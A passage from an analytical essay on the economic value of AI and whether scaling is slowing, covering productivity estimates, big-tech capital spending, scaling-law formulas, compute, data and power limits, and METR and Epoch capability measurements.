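The row is also evidence against Acemoglu's estimate, since the newer inputs give a gain after two years that is already more than a third of his ten-year total of 0.66 percent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of inputs measure slightly different things. Korinek and colleagues also had to assume the 10 percent figure for use, and if the true figure is 5 percent, the gain to date is half as large. But unless adoption stops soon, Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low, and it can be too low even if the models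 never improve again.

### If developers froze today's models

Suppose every developer stopped training new frontier models tomorrow, but everyone could keep using the existing ones and building things with them. How much more would people get out of AI than they do now?

Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor who writes One Useful Thing, has long argued that existing models would transform much work over the following years even if progress stopped. His claim rests on a capability overhang, meaning useful things models can already do but people and firms don't yet use them for. Lambert made a similar argument on Interconnects in late 2024. He thought the models of the time could do many things that nobody had discovered or knew other people would value, and that developers could build many more products with them. The coding products that followed proved him at least partly right, although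 they also ran on better models.

We can roughly estimate the overhang from Korinek's inputs. If the share of suitable work that people do with AI rose from 10 to 40 percent and everything else in the mid-2026 row stayed the same, the productivity gain would rise from 0.25 to 1 percent. At 100 percent, it would be 2.5 percent, so adoption alone could make frozen models worth about ten times what they are worth now. The limit may be higher, because the 14 percent in that row mostly covers tasks people already often use Claude for and leaves out uses that hardly anyone has tried. It may also be lower, if the people who have adopted AI so far are the ones it helps most.

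Several other things could still get better:

- **Prices.** Faster chips and cleverer ways of sharing them among customers would make the same model cheaper to run. Developers could also train small models to copy what large ones do.
- **The software around the model.** An agent with better tools, and a second agent to criticise its work, can finish jobs that the same model fails at alone.
- **Workflows.** In a survey that PYMNTS describes, 78 percent of companies would let agents read their systems but not act on them, and only 2 percent would let agents run routine work alone.
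- **Fine-tuning.** This is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. A hospital could use it to teach a model how its doctors write discharge letters.

Some fine-tuning would be necessary just to keep present models as useful as they are now, because a frozen model lacks next year's tax rules unless someone supplies them. The companies in the PYMNTS survey may also be right to withhold permission from agents. After the Hugging Face attack, a manager has good reason not to let an agent change customer records, and better software around the model can only partly remove that reason.

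The two Anthropic researchers told Patel that existing methods could automate white-collar work within about five years, which is a much bigger claim than Mollick's. A model can transform a job without replacing the person who does it, often because it isn't reliable enough to replace them.

Take an invented insurance firm that sends customers letters about their claims. An employee costs $20 per letter if she writes it herself and $5 if she only checks a model's draft. She rewrites the bad drafts at the usual $20. A wrong letter that goes out unchecked costs the firm $200 in complaints and corrections. Assume that she catches every error and that the model costs almost nothing:

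| Drafts the model gets right | Employee writes every letter | Employee checks every draft | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $20 | $11 | $60 |
| 90% | $20 | $7 | $20 |
| 98% | $20 | $5.40 | $4 |
| 99.8% | $20 | $5.04 | $0.40 |

If progress stops when the model gets 90 percent of drafts right, the firm can still cut its cost per letter from $20 to $7, which most people would call a transformation. The cost would never fall to 40 cents, because someone would always have to check the drafts. Fine-tuning on the firm's own letters might get the model to 98 percent, but eliminating the last errors in harder jobs may require a better model. Mollick's claim therefore seems plausible for work that is much quicker to check than to do, but less convincing where checking takes nearly as long, as when a lawyer has to reread every case that a model cites.

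### Does the value arrive late?

The electric motors that supporters of slow diffusion cite did take a long time to pay off. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. They passed half around 1920, and factory productivity surged in the following decade. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers, too, had been slow to pay off. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Apollo Academy's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve* quotes that line and applies it to AI.

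The motors are a weaker example of what would happen if a technology stood still, because motors and electricity both got cheaper over those decades. This helped factory owners afford a separate motor for each machine. The example was also chosen partly with hindsight, since economic history books rarely cover technologies that never overcome a disappointing first decade.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation for such delays, the productivity J-curve. A hospital might assign 5 of its 100 staff to spend a year reorganising its records and retraining colleagues to work with AI, and treat 5 percent fewer patients that year. Its measured productivity would fall, even though the staff had built something valuable that the statistics don't count. If the hospital later treated 10 percent more patients than it did before the project, its productivity would have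 dipped and then climbed above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

Until the upswing comes, however, a J-curve looks the same as wasted money, and Slok writes that there may or may not be a J-curve for AI. A fair test would follow the firms that reorganised earliest, which should begin to pull ahead of similar firms within a few years if the theory applies to AI. McKinsey's unchanged 37 percent suggests that an upswing had not spread widely by the middle of 2026, but a year is a short time for a hospital to rearrange its records.

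Firms should be able to adopt AI faster than they adopted electric motors in at least one way. The programmer at the insurance firm could start using a model in an afternoon, while a factory owner might have needed a new building to use electric motors. But her firm may take years to revise its rules about who approves changes to the payments system, as a firm revising similar rules would have in 1900.

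A late payoff may not raise the growth rate much either. Jones points out that American income per person has grown by an average of about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity and computers arrived. An ordinary desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth stayed near 2 percent. These inventions may well have kept growth from falling, which would make them enormously valuable even though growth didn't visibly speed up, and the same could be true of AI.

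### What investors are paying for

The people paying for data centres need much more than useful models. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals their plans for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion.

Three of the four companies now spend more than their businesses bring in. 王 puts third-quarter free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, at minus $33.5 billion for Amazon, minus $9.1 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion for Meta and $18.6 billion for Microsoft. Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that, with Oracle included, the five companies' capital spending over nine months exceeded the cash from their operations for the first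 time in data going back to 2011. They have made up the difference from reserves, borrowing and share sales.

A company that pays for a data centre now and earns the money back over several years will have less cash at first. Alphabet's figure also includes a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union and a growing stock of chips that it plans to sell. Investors were still alarmed. Meta's shares fell even though its earnings looked strong at first glance (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Alphabet's shares lost more than 12 percent in their worst day since the company went public. PYMNTS reports that in a Bank of America survey in November, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre builders to announce a spending cut within six months.

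The frozen-model calculation gives a rough sense of how much the companies behind this spending are counting on future progress. In an American economy of roughly $30 trillion a year, today's gain of a quarter of a percent is worth about $75 billion a year. The 2.5 percent gain from full use of frozen models would be worth about $750 billion a year. Four companies plan to spend nearly that much in 2026, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for the industry in 2027.

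The comparison is crude. These companies also have customers abroad, use the same buildings for ordinary cloud services and advertising, and provide benefits to consumers that GDP mostly leaves out. On the other hand, AI companies would collect only part of the $750 billion, and full use would take many years. Spending at this pace is hard to justify unless models become considerably more capable. The AI100 panel remarked that AI is not yet paying its way, but that is to be expected at this stage, whether or not the investment succeeds.

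A small example shows how AI can be useful while its investors still need progress. A data centre costs $100 billion to build and wears out after five years. The table gives what it earns each year after running costs, in billions of dollars and ignoring interest. It then compares the results for the company that built it with those for an investor who expected rapid progress and paid $150 billion for the finished data centre:

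| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total | If it cost $100 billion | If it cost $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models freeze, use stays level | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 75 | −25 | −75 |
| Models freeze, use spreads | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 105 | +5 | −45 |
| Models improve, use spreads faster | 15 | 25 | 38 | 52 | 70 | 200 | +100 | +50 |

Customers benefit in every row, or they would stop paying. If the models stop improving but use spreads, the builder roughly breaks even, while the investor loses $45 billion on the data centre even though its customers are satisfied. Whether there is a bubble therefore depends on the price people paid and which row they expected. In July, Slok (2026) noted that analysts expected the free cash flow of the big data-centre builders to more than double over the coming years, which is closer to the bottom row than to the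 middle one.

Slok goes further in a June note for Apollo (2026), arguing that the value of AI companies depends entirely on margins eventually rising at the 493 firms outside the big seven. That seems too strong. If AI saves every insurer $2 a policy, each may have to buy it to keep up with its rivals. The seller can then earn a steady profit even if competition forces insurers to pass the rest of the saving on to policyholders. Companies have paid for accounting software on similar terms for decades.

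The seller would still need to keep its prices up, though, and a freeze would make that harder. An AI company can charge a lot for a model that is clearly better than the others. If nobody improved on the best models, rivals and makers of free models would catch up, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the chips, which would benefit customers. The leading companies would save the huge sums they now spend on training, so some might do well anyway, as Sutskever expected, but those that had borrowed heavily against future growth would struggle to repay their debts.

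Slok calculates that AI investment is growing by about 0.85 percent of GDP each year, compared with roughly 0.5 percent at the peak of the American housing boom (Asianet Newsable's *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy* reports his estimate). He warns that investment could shrink just as fast if demand is weaker than expected. In that case, people outside technology companies, such as builders and electricians, would lose work even if every existing model kept running.

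If the investor in the table went bankrupt, the programmer at the insurance firm might hardly notice. Someone could buy the data centre for $50 billion, earn $75 billion from it even if use stayed level, and keep the programmer's subscription cheap. It would be much harder to find anyone willing to pay for the next data centre.

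## Whether scaling is reaching its limits

The value of the next data centre depends on how much a model improves when its developer spends more on training. Researchers have measured this improvement quite precisely for prediction error, but they disagree about whether the returns are good.

### The two formulas

When a model predicts the next token in a text, its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. The error is about 2 if that probability was 13.5 percent, and about 1 if it was 37 percent. Researchers average this error over a lot of text that the model was not trained on.

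Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models at OpenAI, most of them tiny by today's standards, and found that the average error fell along a smooth curve. Dario Amodei, who then worked there, was one of them. If L is the error and C is the training computation, spent as efficiently as possible, then

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the error falls by 11 percent. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the computation, which is about a million.

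Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, but they pointed out that it must flatten before the error reaches zero. Nobody can know for certain how a stranger's next sentence will begin, so even a perfect model would make some errors. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave this unavoidable error its own term:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

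Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with a perfect model. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from too little training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from more than 400 models.

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to be trained on less text. The 2020 results implied that with ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computation as an earlier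 model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how developers schedule training. They make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as a run nears its planned end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured errors partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have if they had been planned as short runs. Developers followed the advice for about two years. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a scaling law as a local fit, not a universal theorem.

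The table compares the two formulas for a model whose error starts at 2.00. For the second formula, it assumes a floor of 1.70 and a remainder that shrinks as C^−0.15 when model and text grow together. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Training computation | Error by the 2020 formula | Error with a floor of 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10× | 1.78 | 1.91 |
| 100× | 1.59 | 1.85 |
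| 1,000× | 1.42 | 1.81 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.00 | 1.74 |

If the error really has a floor, the figures in the middle column become impossible by the third row. A better model could remove at most 0.30 of the original error, and a hundred times the computation removes half of that. Halving the error therefore takes a million times the computation if all mistakes are counted, but only a hundred times if unavoidable mistakes are left out.

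### Why error is a poor guide to ability

A solution to a mathematics problem might be 1,000 tokens long, with ten tokens that determine which method to use and the rest made up of routine algebra and phrases like "it follows that". If a larger model raises the probability of the right token at those ten places from 10 to 90 percent and predicts the other 990 as before, the average error per token falls by only 0.022, or about 1 percent if it started at 2. But the chance of getting all ten right rises from one in ten billion to 35 percent.

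Error can also fall further than that while ability hardly changes, as with the rare surnames and legal notices. A developer can therefore use error to check that training is working, but not to predict what the model will be able to do afterwards.

GPT-4 used about 5,000 times as much training computation as GPT-2. By the 2020 formula, that increase would cut error by about 35 percent. GPT-2 could barely keep a story going for a page, and nobody could have predicted from a 35 percent cut in error that GPT-4 would be able to pass professional exams.

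### Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord values present AI but doubts scaling. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he compared using the best models to discussing an unfamiliar topic with a good university researcher over a beer, though he expects at least one blatant error an hour. He argues in his essay *The Scaling Paradox* that the scaling laws show very poor returns, and he told 80,000 Hours that they have held up well but describe "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

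He first objects to how Kaplan and colleagues drew their charts. They used logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, and cropped the charts so that the line runs from one corner to the other. On the computation chart, the error halves while the computation grows a millionfold. If accuracy means one divided by the error, the computation required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem manageable when the computation it requires grows that fast.

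Ord adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as the model before. An increase that large should be expected to produce a noticeable improvement. He accepts that better algorithms reduce the computation needed, but says they only lower the starting amount, and that computation must still rise just as steeply for further improvement.

He doesn't conclude that the companies were foolish. A large company could afford even a thousandfold increase in cost, and the last small improvement might be worth far more than the first. A model that makes one error in a hundred legal contracts may sell for much more than one that makes two.

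Ord is right that each step takes far more resources than the last, and people who see only the straight lines may miss this. But his measure of accuracy makes the returns look worse than they are, because it includes unavoidable error. It also can't show a change like the one in the mathematics example, where 1 percent less error made a hopeless model useful.

#### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

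Ord later argued that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly too. He thinks most of its gains come from teaching models to use longer reasoning well. Models also improve somewhat when the length of their answers is fixed, but not enough to sustain AI progress.

One reason to expect poor returns is that a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, a passage of 10,000 tokens gives the model 10,000 predictions to correct. If it instead writes 10,000 tokens while trying to fix a program, the checker may return only pass or fail. That result is more relevant to the job because it shows whether the model's own approach worked, but the developer pays for a lot of computation to get one bit of information.

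If longer reasoning brings most of the gains, customers have to pay for it with every answer. Ord warns that charts of these gains are easy to misread. Suppose a model scores 40 percent at $1 per problem and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending. On an axis that spaces $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 equally, the scores form a straight line, although the last 10 points cost an extra $900 per problem.

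However, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of those rates, a $1,000 answer would cost about $12 two years later. Developers can also train the next model on answers that took long reasoning to find, so that it reaches them more quickly. Ord's argument works best for the most advanced models at any given time, which are always expensive to run at full strength.

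He has also proposed a simple model of why agents fail at long jobs, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the job would take a person. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a one-hour job would have a 25 percent chance of finishing a two-hour job and an 80 percent chance of finishing a job of about 19 minutes. Halving the failure rate would double the length of job an agent could finish at any given success rate, so steady improvement could rapidly lengthen the jobs agents can do. The pattern does not hold everywhere, since success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer.

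Ord concludes that extra compute will bring less progress than many people had expected. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he suggests that the shift towards inference-time compute may also end an era in AI governance. For example, a law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would miss gains from longer reasoning.

### What exponential growth does to the curve

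A millionfold increase sounds absurd until one looks at how fast the inputs have grown. Ord himself cites estimates from Epoch AI that training computation was growing about 4 times a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these act like a twelvefold increase. The table shows how long a millionfold increase would take at each rate:

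| What grows | Effective growth per year | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and algorithms | 12× | 5.6 |
| Computation alone | 4× | 10 |
| Algorithms alone | 3× | 12.6 |

Better algorithms cut the starting cost to a third of its previous level every year, which is a second source of exponential growth and needs no new power stations. This is the best reply to Ord's point that better algorithms only lower the starting cost.

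Forecasts based on computation alone can also leave out improvements in how people use a model. In an older analysis, Georgetown University's CSET reported that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of a model's programs that worked from about 65 to 75 percent. By the same trend, a billion-dollar model would reach 80 percent and a trillion-dollar model 90 percent. The actual records were already higher, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

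The returns to computation still diminish steeply. Developers have so far kept making progress by multiplying what they put in, and the practical question is how long they can continue.

### What developers could run out of

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether the computation used in training could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 used, a slightly bigger jump than from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

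The largest training run with a published estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 25 times the total for GPT-4 a little over two years earlier, which almost exactly matches the growth Epoch AI assumed. Companies rarely disclose such figures now, so outsiders know less about the training runs of 2026 than about the data centers that could host them.

#### Text

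The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, many of them junk or repetition. Epoch AI estimates that by 2030 developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, after filtering the text, reusing some of it, and adding images, audio and video.

A common rule drawn from Hoffmann's results is to train on 20 tokens for each parameter. By that rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs about 800 trillion tokens, which is twice the low estimate and a small fraction of the high one. But developers often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If they made the 2030 model a third of the size and trained it on three times as much text, it would need about 2.5 quadrillion tokens.

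Text therefore becomes a real constraint by about 2030, though the range of estimates is too wide to give an exact date. A shortage would arrive gradually, because a developer short of new text can train a model on the same text several times or on exercises written by another model. Both help less than fresh text of the same quality. The AI100 panel already lists scarce data as one reason to change methods.

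#### Chips

Researchers compare AI chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. In its 2030 analysis, Epoch AI expected manufacturers to make enough chips for a single training run on 100 million H100 equivalents, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. A run on 100 million could reach 9 × 10²⁹ operations, so the target of 2 × 10²⁹ would need about 22 million of them.

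That is slightly more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The largest single site in late 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was due to reach about 1.1 million in July. One run using the whole site could reach about 10²⁸ operations, a twentieth of the target. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace a site twenty times as large would open around the start of 2029. The largest planned site on its list, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies a doubling only about every ten months. Even at that slower pace, a single site would reach the target by early 2030, and developers can also link several sites.

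Builders are roughly keeping up with the 2024 analysis. But growth in new computing capacity has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT, from roughly 6 times a year in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year now, according to Epoch AI.

Companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so when demand outgrows a company's supply of chips, it must turn customers away or train less. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4 times, though its figures for demand were rough. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing, told Scientific American that people had long overlooked how much computation it takes to run models for users. Newer chips have eased the shortage but not ended it. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that capacity for running agents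 had grown 4.6 times in a year, much faster than raw computing power, because these chips suit the work better.

#### Electric power

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit developers would reach. Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger, but more efficient chips, simpler arithmetic and longer training should together cut the power needed per operation 24-fold. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or nearly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, later estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

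In 2026 the largest sites each drew about 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record has doubled every ten months. At that rate, a 6-gigawatt site would arrive in a little over two years and a 16-gigawatt site in a little over three. For comparison, an aluminium smelter, one of the existing factories that use the most electricity, draws about 1 gigawatt. But a developer can spread a run across sites on different electricity grids, and one willing to pay can have new gas or solar plants built in three to five years. The country has enough spare power for a few such runs, and the difficulty is mostly getting it to the right place on time.

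#### Money

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. It projected that the leading machine of June 2030 would cost $200 billion, a figure reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By 2026 the largest known site had cost about $35 billion.

The leading companies can probably finance the next step in scaling. Anthropic's spending on computation has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

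In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of the world's chips. If they had 20 percent between them and grew fourfold a year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. There would then be few chips left to take from anyone else, and they could grow only as fast as the industry.

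To keep training runs growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled that each year, it would spend $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7 percent of the world's current annual output. You thinks this is feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically. Spending seems the limit most likely to end the current pace, and it would do so around 2030 whether or not developers find more training text.

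#### Training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can mark and that are about as hard as the model can manage. The model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Suppose it tries each task eight times. If it has an even chance of success, the eight attempts will almost always include both successes and failures. If its chance is 99 percent, all eight succeed 92 percent of the time, leaving the model nothing to compare. The same problem occurs at 1 percent, when all eight usually fail.

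As the model improves, some of the developer's tasks become too easy to be useful. Replacing them gets more expensive as the tasks get longer, since someone must design a realistic week-long project, devise a reliable way to grade it and pay for the model to attempt it many times. In fields like law or management, it may take years to find out whether an attempt was any good.

This limit is the hardest to quantify. Lambert says the tasks labs buy are of poor quality, which suggests there is still a lot of room for improvement, and models can help write new ones. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* raises the deeper worry that current training for reasoning may mostly bring out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If so, better tasks would eventually stop helping unless pretraining improved as well. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to believe that this training only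 brings out existing abilities, but they do not show how far it can go outside mathematics and code.

### Small models that overtake large ones

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the relationship between training computation and performance is uncertain and changes quickly. Her case against scaling does not depend on anything running out. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and this result was not a fluke. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) describes another, in which the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

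By late 2024, the leading models were much smaller than GPT-4 but better. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts them at roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size, using an estimate of about 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against larger training runs than against large parameter counts, because each is between a recent small model and an old large one. A fairer test would compare small and large models that the same developer trained in the same year with the same methods, and in those comparisons the larger model usually performs better. Kimi K2.6, the best open model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, had about a trillion parameters.

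Hooker's evidence matters more to investors than to anyone forecasting what AI will be able to do. If a company spends $1 billion to train the best model, a rival may be able to match it two years later for a small fraction of the price. The company then has less time to earn its money back, even though the field still advances.

### Three different endings

Scaling could continue even if pretraining stopped bringing worthwhile gains. Developers short of good text could put their extra chips into reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, as they have increasingly done since late 2024. Ord's analyses suggest that each improvement takes more compute this way, so progress may still slow.

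Scaling could stop, or at least slow to the pace of the chip industry. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, developers would need until around 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining computation. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds continued growth feasible on every important trend, but lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the credible reasons for a slowdown. Regulation has become a less remote possibility since that report, because Amodei has called for companies to agree on a slower pace.

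Even if spending levels off, You does not expect progress to halt, because companies would go on adding chips for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could train new models with the computation they had. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year while computation stood still, effective computation would grow at a little under half its former rate on a logarithmic scale. Growth might be slower than that, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Still, METR found that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, so something else can drive progress for at least a while.

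Scaling could also continue while progress stops in the abilities someone cares about most. LeCun expects language models to stay bad at planning in the physical world however much text and computation they get, and forecasts of how many chips or power stations will be built are not evidence for or against his view.

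## Whether measured progress has slowed

Progress up to late 2026 was at least as fast as in earlier years on two measures that cover enough years to compare. METR's time horizon is the length of job that a model can finish, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Developers kept adding computation through 2026, so progress should have slowed if the added computation were producing smaller and smaller gains. People now argue mainly about whether progress has sped up, and whether AI's help with research is the reason.

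### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects software and research tasks and works out how long each one takes a skilled person. Models then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length, and one way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

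Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Take a model with a horizon of 5 hours and a k of 0.86, both invented:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 25 hours | 20% |

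This model has a five-hour horizon at 50 percent success and a one-hour horizon at 80 percent. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that 50 percent is a low bar and points out that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent. He is right that the headline figure is a poor guide to dependable work, since no employer would be happy with an assistant who fails every second job. But his objection is more to the level than to the trend. If k stays the same, the 80 percent horizon doubles whenever the 50 percent horizon does, and METR finds that the two have grown at similar rates. A 99 percent horizon would be very hard to measure directly, because if two tasks in every hundred were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98 percent.

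The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

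The first four come from a January update in which METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The January update put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Part of this apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks, since the old collection had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The new tasks raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent.

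*METR Time Horizons* interprets the January figures as growth of about tenfold a year, but predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. The reason is that a developer can increase spending on reinforcement learning tenfold within the same total budget by raising its share from 1 to 10 percent, but can't repeat that increase.

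### What the chart can't measure

A test can measure the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could say fairly confidently that the model's time horizon was above five hours, but not how far above. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. By May, METR's best estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

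METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that the tasks behind the original chart mostly took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubts that colleagues can build software tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of the year. By then, agents had completed some very well-specified jobs, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

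Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart. He objects that a program scores every task, that no task involves working with anyone else, and that few tasks penalize mistakes. He also calls the group of people METR timed exceedingly small and biased. If METR's testers took 50 percent longer than typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would be unaffected. But a bias that grew with the length of the task would distort the trend. This has become a worry because METR's January collection had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest.

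The logistic curve converts a model's results into a length of time, but it doesn't determine how many months pass before some model solves the next long task. If models had stopped solving longer tasks in 2025, the points on the chart would have levelled off. *How to game the METR plot* therefore goes too far in objecting that the straight line comes almost automatically from the curve because a model that solves one more task will land near the trend. Its objection about training is stronger, since developers are actively trying to improve on tasks like these.

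### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers more subjects, and it can compare models that never took the same tests. Suppose model A took an easy exam and a medium one, and model B took the medium one and a hard one. The medium exam shows which model is better, and their other results then show how much easier the easy exam is than the hard one. The index does this for many models and benchmarks at once. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the numbers that best reproduce the known scores through the formula

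score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Scores rise steeply with ability when the questions are about equally hard, and gradually when they range from easy to very hard. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning chosen values to two reference models, including 150 for GPT-5, so the size of a point is arbitrary.

| Best model | Date | Index | Points a year since the row above |
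|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The steady acceleration that appears in the last column depends heavily on which models one picks, because the table has so few rows. Using more models, Epoch AI found one clear change, in about April 2024, when the best score began to rise nearly twice as fast, at 14 or 15 points a year. OpenAI released o1 that year, which suggests that reasoning models were a large part of the cause.

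Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three metrics, which mostly cover verifiable tasks in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, but it could have missed a change because it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. Still, the WeirdML result is a reason not to assume that AI progress in writing, management or medicine sped up along with progress in code.

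#### FrontierMath Tier 4

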